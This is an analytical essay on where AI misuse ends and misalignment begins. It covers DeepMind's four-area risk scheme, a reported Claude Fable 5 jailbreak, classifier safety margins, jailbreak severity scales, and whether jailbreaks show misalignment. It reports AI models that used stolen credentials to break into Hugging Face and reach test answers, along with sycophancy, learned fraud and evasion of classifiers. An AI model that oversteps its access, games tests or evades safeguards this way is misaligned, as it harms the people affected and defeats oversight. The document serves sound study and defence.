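# The blurry boundary between AI misuse and AI misalignment

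## How misuse, misalignment and mistakes are defined

Researchers commonly sort the harms caused by artificial intelligence (AI) by where they begin. In misuse, a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose. In misalignment, the system itself acts against what its makers intended. Preventing misuse involves keeping criminals away from the system, while preventing misalignment involves building a system that behaves as its makers want. Many real events fit neither description well, and some fit both. A boundary case is an event that reasonable definitions place in different categories, or in none.

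Fraud with cloned voices is a clear case of misuse, because the user intends to steal and the software does what the user wants. Scammers use AI tools to imitate a company executive or a family member and persuade the victim to send money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to an impostor posing as a loved one.

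One example of misalignment occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test on some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one it had not yet released. Without being told to, the models accessed the internet and used stolen or compromised credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

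Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that analysts already commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. By an accident they meant harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. They objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the incentives and circumstances that make a harm likely regardless of who or what takes the last step. The three-way division into accident, misuse and structure comes from them.

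Their main illustration was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. Better vision software would therefore not have helped. The engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

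### Four areas of risk

Dafoe was later one of the thirty authors of a finer division from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most mental work):

- Misuse: a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. The user may ask the system for help, modify it or deploy it. Their example is a hacker who gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure.
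- Misalignment: an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A system might, for instance, give confident answers that survive human checking although it knows them to be wrong.
- Mistake: an AI system produces a short run of outputs that directly causes harm, without knowing that they would do so, and the user did not ask for the harm.
- Structural risk: harm that arises from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented.

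Shah and colleagues drop the old category of accident because they divide unintended behaviour according to what the system knew. Google DeepMind (2025) still used "accidents" as the name for the third area, mistakes, when it announced the paper. The word "short" in the definition of a mistake separates mistakes from structural risks. The social setting stays roughly constant during a short run of outputs, whereas structural harms build up slowly enough that people have time, in principle, to counteract them.

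Shah and colleagues chose these areas to group harms that call for similar countermeasures. They therefore sorted harms by which party, if any, has bad intent, not by subject matter, so a cyberattack can be misuse or misalignment depending on who is behind it. They say the areas are not a categorization because they are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the laboratory, which would be both misuse and misalignment. In such cases, Shah and colleagues would start with the countermeasures for both.

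Misuse and misalignment also overlap in cases other than conspiracies of that kind. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, an interview with one of the paper's authors, Filan pointed out that if misalignment means that a model knowingly does a bad thing, then a model that knowingly helps a criminal is both misused and misaligned. Albanie agreed and said that the areas serve mainly to organize countermeasures. Filan also raised the case of one AI system that asks another for dangerous information. The first system is misaligned and the second is misused, though no human has done anything wrong. Albanie said that the paper leaves such exchanges out of scope. The overlaps matter little to a laboratory planning its defences, which can apply both sets of measures to one danger, but they cause more trouble for anyone who later has to classify an incident.

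### Intrinsic and extrinsic reasons

Much depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues define very broadly. They ask where the cause of a harmful output lies, rather than what the machine knows. Their test amounts to four steps.

1. Take an output that caused harm.
2. Find the factor on which the harm depended.
3. Ask whether the AI system could in principle have predicted that factor. If it could, the factor must be present in the model or in its training, and the reason for the harm is intrinsic. If the factor lay in surroundings that nobody had described to the model, the reason is extrinsic.
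4. An intrinsic reason that the developer would not endorse makes the case one of misalignment. An extrinsic reason makes it a mistake, provided that the user did not ask for the harm.

It is enough that researchers could train a probe to detect the factor, even if the model can't state it in words. A probe is a small program that reads a particular piece of information from the model's internal activity.

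Suppose an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and has not mentioned it. The harm depends on the funeral, which no inspection of the model would reveal, so the reason for the harm is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent (a system that takes actions with tools over many steps) that runs a power grid. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it sends too much current through the line, burns it out and causes a blackout.

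Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, counts as misalignment because its possible causes are intrinsic, whether or not anything in the model resembles a decision to flatter. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it. The model's verdict matched the user's view 80 percent of the time. One possible cause is that human raters gave higher scores during training to answers that agreed with them. Another is that some part of the model infers the user's feelings, which then influence the verdict. Shah and colleagues sort intrinsic reasons into these two groups, faulty inputs to training and flawed cognition, and concede that the line between them may not be clear.

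The outage in the power-grid example would be classified differently if it had a different cause. Suppose that the agent's inputs had included the maintenance record, and that training had rewarded the agent for delivering power and never penalized it for damaging equipment. The line would burn out in the same way, but the outage would be misalignment because the cause would lie in the training.

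Shah and colleagues list a loan-scoring program's bias against a minority as misalignment, though few people would ordinarily say that the program "knows" it is biased. They also include a trading system that learned to commit fraud and "honestly believes" that its trades were legitimate, because training punished only the frauds that got caught. This broad meaning lets developers identify misalignment without first settling what goes on in a machine's mind, and it covers a good deal of harmful behaviour that has a traceable cause in training but involves no conscious deceit. The drawback is that the word suggests guilt even when it describes a statistical pattern, so readers who meet it in a news report will probably imagine something closer to the Hugging Face break-in.

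The test works better for missing information than for missing ability. As a present-day example of a mistake, Shah and colleagues cite an AI system that failed to recognize a sarcastic text and passed on, as serious advice, the suggestion to add glue so that cheese sticks to pizza. Unlike in the funeral case, no relevant circumstance was hidden from the system. A more capable model might have recognized the joke from the text itself, so the shortcoming was arguably in the model, which would make the reason for it intrinsic. One could reply that this particular model did not detect the sarcasm at all, and that a probe would have found no trace of it. Which answer is right depends on how broadly one reads "in principle", and the paper does not settle this, saying only that mistakes come from a lack of capabilities or information.

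The test is also harder for some people to run than for others. Shah and colleagues hold that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on a given input, because the causes of misalignment are in the model and its training, while assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks requires looking at the wider setting. This is convenient for a developer, who can examine the model, but an outside investigator, a journalist or a court will usually have only the outputs and some account of the circumstances, and will have to guess at the rest.

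### Three questions and an empty column

Structural risk aside, these definitions classify an event by who intended the harm, whether the developer sanctioned it, and what the model knew in the wide sense just described. These three factors give eight combinations.

| | Developer did not sanction the harm | Developer sanctioned the harm |
|---|---|---|
| User intended it, model knew | Misuse, and by the letter also misalignment | Empty |
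| User intended it, model did not know | Misuse | Empty |
| User did not intend it, model knew | Misalignment | Empty |
| User did not intend it, model did not know | Mistake | Empty |

The right-hand column is empty because misuse and misalignment both require harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake requires consequences that the developer did not intend. Structural risk does not belong in that column either, since Shah and colleagues reserve it for harms that no human or AI intends. Suppose a developer licenses a model to a client for a purpose that will injure people, everyone involved understands this, and the model performs as agreed. The injuries fall under none of the four areas. A laboratory's own intentions are a natural baseline for planning its safeguards, but a poor one for judging the laboratory.

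The column headings are also hard to apply when a developer has no view on a harm. Developers clearly don't want power cuts, but "the developer's intent" may not refer to anything definite when the developer never considered a use, or when its published rules forbid the use and its sales staff tolerate it. The definitions also mention only the developer, although other parties can give or withhold permission. A customer may authorize what the developer forbids, and the law may forbid what both of them allow.

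The table has no row for negligence. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (an x-risk is a risk to humanity's existence), one commenter placed disasters that come from negligence, and that nobody intends, between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that when a product fails, people who call it an accident are often assigning blame, as they do to Boeing over the 737 MAX. People do use the word that way, but the table has nowhere to record the blame. A careless user did not intend the harm, so the event is classed as misalignment or a mistake, and both of those categories describe the machine.

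The Uber crash is another example of this gap. Nobody intended a death, and the car had detected the victim. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to illustrate structural pressure. But the later DeepMind definition limits structural risks to those that no single change of behaviour or safety control would have removed, and leaving the emergency brake on would have prevented this crash. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to add to the others, so that one event could have both a culprit and a structural cause. The DeepMind definition is narrower because it treats structural risk as one of four separate categories.

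### Two rival schemes

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead sort by hostile intent alone. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes under uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They argue that the two need different tools, and give the example of Alice sending Bob a message. To detect errors caused by line noise, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob computes it again on arrival. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one for the altered text. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob, even though the damage to the message could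 be identical in both cases.

Lin and colleagues divide misuse into two kinds. Misuse in a safety context includes cases where a language model gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data and a user relies on that advice. Under the DeepMind definitions, this would be a mistake or misalignment, not misuse, because the user meant no harm. Misuse in a security context is deliberate exploitation. Lin and colleagues' main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model crafted text that overrides its instructions and makes it write malicious code. This category has an advantage over the DeepMind definition of misuse, which mentions only the user, because it covers any adversary, such as a stranger who plants instructions in a web page that an agent will later read.

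The scheme works less well for models that deceive. Lin and colleagues place misaligned objectives under safety, among the non-malicious failures. But a model that hides its conduct from its overseers has more in common with an attacker than with a random fault, and by their own argument about tools, it calls for defences that work against an opponent. Shah and colleagues draw that conclusion. They label the AI system itself as the adversary in cases of misalignment, and they borrow from computer security the idea of treating a model as an untrusted insider.

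The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) divides AI risks into three categories: malicious use, where actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm; malfunctions, where systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. An investigator who uses this scheme does not have to establish what the model knew. However, the scheme puts a fabricated citation in the same category as an AI system that evades its overseers, although the work needed to prevent them has little in common.

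Bengio and colleagues, too, state that their categories are not exhaustive or mutually exclusive. For example, they discuss manipulation under malicious use, but include sycophancy and companion apps that developers have optimized for engagement and that can foster psychological dependence, neither of which requires a malicious actor. This puts sycophancy under malicious use, whereas the other document puts it under misalignment.

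The schemes also differ on the empty column. Harm that a user intends and a developer approves is neither an unintended outcome nor an attack on the system, so it falls outside both safety and security as Lin and colleagues define them. The *International AI Safety Report* defines malicious use without any condition about the developer, so its definition includes deliberate harm whether or not the developer approves. Its scheme is the only one of the three that covers the first two cells of that column.

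### Three kinds of work

Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving as intended under unusual or hostile inputs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe associated it with accidents and described it as not failing catastrophically when errors or new circumstances arise. In the DeepMind paper, robustness is one of the remedies for mistakes. It is part of staged deployment, in which engineers build a system to a high standard of robustness, test it widely, and raise the stakes only as they find and fix problems, as the makers of self-driving cars do. A related remedy is a shield, a separate check that an action is safe before the system carries it out. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their main programme because they think ordinary safety engineering should keep mistakes from causing severe harm.

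Misuse safeguards are measures against harmful users. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts, and restrict the most dangerous capabilities to vetted customers. They also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs and block those they detect as harmful. Shah and colleagues also propose protecting the model's weights from theft, because a thief can often remove the other safeguards with a little further training. All of this costs money and gets in the way of legitimate users, so they suggest first testing whether a model is capable enough to help with severe harm, and adding the heavier measures once it is.

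Alignment research tries to make a model's own aims and dispositions match what its developers intend. The DeepMind programme begins with oversight, which means finding ways to judge a model's outputs correctly even when the model is more capable than its judges, partly with help from other AI systems. Developers then use those judgements in training and look for situations where the model needs more of them for its good behaviour to carry over to new circumstances. Shah and colleagues aim for overseers who know everything that the model "knew" when it produced an output, and who endorse only outputs that deserve it. Such overseers could rule out misalignment, but the model could still design, in good faith, a compound with destructive properties that nobody foresaw. Successful alignment also wouldn't prevent the harms in the table's right-hand column, since a perfectly aligned model does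 what its developer intends.

In practice, the three kinds of work overlap. Refusal training is a safeguard against misuse, but it does little good if it fails against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI system to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Resistance to hostile inputs is, by definition, robustness. The DeepMind plan uses monitoring both to catch criminals and to detect misbehavior by the model itself. One difference, Albanie said in the interview with Filan, is that a company checking its customers can use a person's history in the outside world as evidence of their intentions, but has no comparable record for a model.

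## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a few trusted partners, for defensive security work under its Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had applied to any model.

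Within days, US officials heard that researchers had found a way past those safeguards. The researchers worked at Amazon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. They had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials also heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security.

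On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, but companies that had built Fable 5 into their products risked an interruption even if all their staff were American.

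Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block what the researchers had done. The government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that materially advance capabilities, perhaps in return for a more predictable relationship, as Quartz (2026) reported.

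### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, and that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work.

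Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but at least one outside expert who saw the findings agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, wrote "It's not a jailbreak" and described the results as capabilities that defenders need, Fortune (2026) reported. She has said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an account quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Techzine also judged the bypass minor at most and the government's response disproportionate in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

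The public knows the government's side mostly from secondhand accounts. According to CNAS, officials received the report from what they called a "highly credible trusted partner", and the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It told Fortune and others that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all releases of new frontier models.

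Officials had reason to be cautious on June 12. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and an official who had just heard of one successful bypass could not know how much further it would go. The joint review of the evidence came later. But the order didn't fit the danger well, because it barred only foreign users. If the bypass had really made Fable 5 dangerous, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one. Americans lost access too only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

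### Classifiers and the safety margin

Anthropic protects Fable 5 with several layers of defence because it does not expect any one of them to work every time. They include refusal training, access controls, searches of past use for signs of abuse, and classifiers that run during conversations. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead.

Misuse depends on the user's intent, but a classifier has access only to the text, and a hired security tester can type the same words as a thief. In a second post, published after the model's return, Anthropic accepts that in many cases legitimate work and misuse differ only in who is doing the work and who authorized it. Its classifiers therefore sort requests by the kind of task.

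Anthropic wants to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power system. It also wants to block what it calls high-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. Security professionals do much of this every day, and Anthropic expects to keep blocking it until it has a better way to give access only to people it trusts. Anthropic allows many requests for low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, but still blocks a large fraction of them. It does not intend to block benign work such as debugging and installing patches, but some of that gets blocked anyway.

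Anthropic blocks low-risk requests deliberately and calls this the safety margin. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier rates how dangerous each request looks from 0 to 100, that harmful requests rate 60 or more, and that an attacker has found a disguise that lowers any request's rating by 15 points. If the classifier blocks everything from 60 upwards, the disguise lets through harmful requests that would have rated between 60 and 75. If the classifier blocks everything from 30 upwards, the disguise lets through only requests that would have rated between 30 and 45, none of which are harmful. The lower threshold also catches harmful requests that the classifier underrates. However, it blocks every innocent request rated between 30 and 60, and there will be many of these because most people who ask about code have no criminal intent.

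Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. Minor ones reach only into the margin or slightly beyond it, narrow harmful ones obtain a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones obtain a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

This description suits the list of vulnerabilities better than the exploit code. Anthropic lists writing exploits as a high-risk use, which puts it outside the margin. A bare demonstration may not count as exploit writing in the company's sense, but Anthropic's main defence is that much weaker models could write the same code. That argument concerns what an attacker gained rather than the kind of task. The margin also explains some of the dispute over the word "jailbreak". The Amazon researchers got Fable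 5 to do something its classifiers were meant to block, so the word applies in its usual sense. Moussouris was judging the output, which she considered ordinary defensive work.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company did not publish a rate for these errors. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes one, in which a security practitioner using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks ended up talking to Opus 4.8. Willison quoted an argument that nobody can remove this capability from a model without making it worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

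Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop these requests, the fix may do little to hinder an attacker.

Other tests suggest that Fable 5's safeguards were strong but not impenetrable. Citing Anthropic's documentation of the model, CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks with tools within days. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July the security nonprofit FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them but none in Fable 5. These results are compatible because FAR.AI built its attacks from publicly documented techniques and counted only those that worked on more than three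 quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, so it would not have counted a narrow bypass like Amazon's.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber cites a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, which Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published in June 2026.

### Grading jailbreaks by what an attacker gains

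If some jailbreaks will always succeed, developers and governments need a way to tell the trivial ones from the dangerous ones, and in June they had no agreed way of doing so. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity and each level is several times more serious than the one below. It has four axes:

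- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score drops if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful parts.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
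- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique, once known, into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The sum of the four scores determines the level. Reviewers can then raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has produced a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, but they cannot lower it. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale: a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a database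 attack that common tutorials already explain is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates why capability gain matters with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could, the attacker would have had a way into a great many systems that nobody else knew about. Capability gain would be high, and the other three axes would add to the score. If someone jailbroke a present-day model to find the same flaw, capability gain would be 0 because every scanner already detects it. Scoring would stop there, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the second score is lower because the tools available to everyone else have improved.

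The scale therefore cannot measure a model's aims, because a score can change with the market for hacking tools while the model's behaviour stays the same. The amount of skilled prompting a jailbreak needs does affect the score, but as a measure of the attacker's effort, not as evidence of what the model was inclined to do. That is sensible for deciding how fast to respond. One company's poor safeguards can also lower the scores for jailbreaks of competitors' models, because a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds less if a rival model will already do the job for an attacker.

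The Amazon finding would apparently have a capability gain of 0, based on Anthropic's account of its tests. That would make it CJS-0, the same rating as the database tutorial, even though it took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks. Readers may reasonably be suspicious of a company that proposes such a scale just after this incident. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies it rates will have a credibility problem, and Techzine saw the proposal as an attempt by Anthropic to write the rules for its whole industry.

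But the basic idea has independent support. CNAS proposed a similar test on June 26, four days before Anthropic outlined its own. CNAS also gave little weight to jailbreaks that obtain only what is already available, and it wanted government agencies to do the grading. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that one came from the other.

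| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak obtains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| Range of tasks | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis | Ease of deployment |
| Ease of obtaining it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
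| Length and autonomy of the task | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |

The Forum scores each of its four components from 0 to 3. A capability gain of 3 means that the jailbroken model is about as capable in an attack as it would be with no safeguards. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating, so a small gain should not become a critical finding just because the technique is famous and easy to use. The Forum stresses that a 0 means ordinary security practice should deal with the problem, not that the problem is harmless. It is taking comments until December 21 (also reported by Kumari in *Explained*) and advises against relying on the framework before then.

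Both industry scales leave out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber raises this problem for Anthropic's draft and compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades. CVSS gave the industry a common way to describe flaws, but it also led organizations to fix them in order of theoretical severity, whether or not anyone was exploiting them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS. In the same way, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot would get the same score as that jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's live systems, although the possible damage is very different.

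### Staff for the safeguards

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving staff from various teams. This was before the Amazon report, so it was not a reaction to the scandal. Anthropic had described the danger as misuse, saying that the model's abilities made it uniquely attractive to malicious actors, and it assigned staff accordingly. This is unusually direct evidence that how a company classifies a risk affects where its people work.

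The danger alone might explain why Anthropic moved staff, but the misuse label may have influenced where they went. The same abilities are dangerous even without a malicious user, as became clear a month later when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own. A company that had thought of that risk first might have assigned the extra people to oversee the model's own conduct. Anthropic did not say which teams gave up staff or how many people moved, so outsiders cannot tell whether alignment research lost any.

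After the episode, Anthropic said it would set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and a programme for outside researchers to submit them. It also said it would dedicate teams and computing power to joint security work with the government. Most of this is for testing what models can do and whether their safeguards hold.

The episode was a failure of a misuse safeguard. It was not itself misuse under the strict definitions, because the Amazon researchers meant no harm and nobody has reported an attack that used their technique. If an attacker had used the technique to do harm, that would have been misuse. It would also have been misalignment if the model had known what it was helping with, regardless of the dispute over what jailbreaks reveal about a model's values. A better misuse safeguard, in particular a classifier robust enough to recognize the request, would have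 prevented the bypass, and Anthropic built one within weeks. Alignment research would probably have done little, because a model with exactly the aims Anthropic wants would still help defenders find flaws in their software and often could not tell who was asking. The users' loss of access was a separate harm. A better classifier would have prevented that too, and an agreed way of grading the finding before the government acted might have done so.

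## Whether a jailbreak shows that a model is misaligned

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot for a harmful purpose is misusing it. Some researchers also consider the jailbreak evidence of misalignment, because the developer meant the model to refuse however the user phrased the request, but others disagree.

In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor and the philosopher Lazar put the responsibility for a jailbreak on the user. Earlier models could produce bigoted text in reply to an innocent prompt. Developers have largely ended that with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. A jailbreak, by contrast, is deliberate, and Narayanan and colleagues call it silly to hold a developer responsible for an insult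 that a user tricked the chatbot into producing. They also think RLHF could never have stopped a determined attacker, who can pay someone to remove the refusals from a model that anyone can download.

This argument is more persuasive about who is to blame than about whether the model is misaligned. Misuse and misalignment can occur together, so a user's harmful intent does not show that the model is aligned. The effort a jailbreak takes also matters. An office clerk who gives customer files to an impostor after weeks of careful deception may be conscientious, but one who gives them to anybody who asks twice probably isn't. Similarly, a jailbreak that takes experts months to find is weak evidence of misalignment, while one that a teenager finds in an afternoon is much stronger evidence.

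*AI is easy to control*, an essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, argues that jailbreaks can't show AI to be hard to control because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". The researcher Sam Marks objected in the discussion under Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Marks argued that the developer wanted a model that would never produce racist text, whatever the input, but a little hostile pressure is enough to produce some, so the developer had failed at alignment and the attacker had succeeded. Marks suggested that this happens partly because models keep tendencies from their first stage of training, such as continuing a text the way a web page plausibly would. Another commenter defended Pope and Belrose by arguing that a human has to jailbreak the model, so a human is still in control.

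The two sides agree on what happens in a jailbreak but disagree about whose control over the model determines whether it is aligned. Common definitions of alignment don't settle this. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), for example, starts from the idea that an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its "designers/users" want. A jailbroken model does what its user wants but its designer doesn't, so it is aligned by the user's standard and misaligned by the designer's. Marks is right under the DeepMind definitions, which use the developer's intent as the standard.

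Pope and Belrose are still right that a model that obeys whoever prompted it most cleverly is not pursuing a plan of its own against humanity. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a critical reply to their essay, accepts that people who worry about human extinction were not using jailbreaks as an argument. But obedience has its own risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that people could use a very powerful AI system to carry out a catastrophic plan only if it was aligned well enough to follow directions, and they conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. They are writing about future systems and say only that the same trade-off might exist today.

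Some people who expect alignment to be difficult have since used jailbreaks as evidence. They point out that "don't help people cause serious harm" is a simple rule, common in training text, that developers have reinforced for years. A model can state the rule and explain why a given request would break it. If rewording the request still gets the model to comply, training has taught it something narrower, perhaps a habit of refusing requests that look like the ones it refused in training. This would be inner misalignment, in which a model behaves well in training because of a goal or habit other than the intended one, and the difference appears only when circumstances change. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise treats weak resistance to hostile inputs as typically a symptom of deeper problems with the model or its safety training.

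The argument that a jailbreak shows misalignment holds only if the jailbreak overcame the model's own refusals and the model recognized the harm. Many jailbreaks don't meet both conditions.

### What gave way and what the model recognized

Suppose a developer doesn't want its chatbot to write cruel verses about private individuals, and a pupil wants one about a classmate. The pupil could succeed in three ways.

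- The developer never trained the model to refuse and relied on an outside classifier. The classifier misses the insult because it turns on a nickname that only the school would understand.
- The developer did train the model to refuse. The pupil claims that the classmate has asked for a teasing birthday poem, and the model writes one that would be harmless if the claim were true.
- The pupil makes it clear that the verse is meant to hurt, but phrases the request in an unusual way, and the model writes it.

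The classifier's failure is almost no evidence about the model, which did what it would have done for anyone. Much of the argument over Claude Fable 5 was about classifiers of this kind. The birthday poem is a case of deception, and the harm comes from the circumstances rather than the poem itself, as it did with the joke at the funeral. Only the openly cruel request supports the claim of inner misalignment, and an investigator can identify such cases only by knowing what the model recognized when it answered.

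Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to measure this. (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots.) They studied three small open models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and recorded each model's internal state at the last word of the user's instruction and again after the fixed markers that close the user's turn. When they removed those markers, the models refused fewer harmful requests. Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 96 to 58.9 percent. This suggested that the models settle on refusing only after the instruction ends.

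For each point, they averaged the model's internal states over two groups of instructions, harmful ones it had refused and harmless ones it had accepted. They then checked which average the internal states were closer to when the model had behaved wrongly. At the end of the instruction, the states for harmful requests that the model went on to accept were still mostly closer to the harmful group. After the closing markers, those states were closer to the accepted group. The models therefore seemed to register harmfulness at one point and prepare a refusal at another, and the second step could fail even when the first worked.

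Let h be the model's internal state at the end of an instruction, H the average state for harmful instructions, and S the average for harmless ones. The harmfulness score is cos(h, H) − cos(h, S), averaged over the model's layers. The cosine measures how closely two states point in the same direction, so a positive score means the instruction looks more like the harmful ones.

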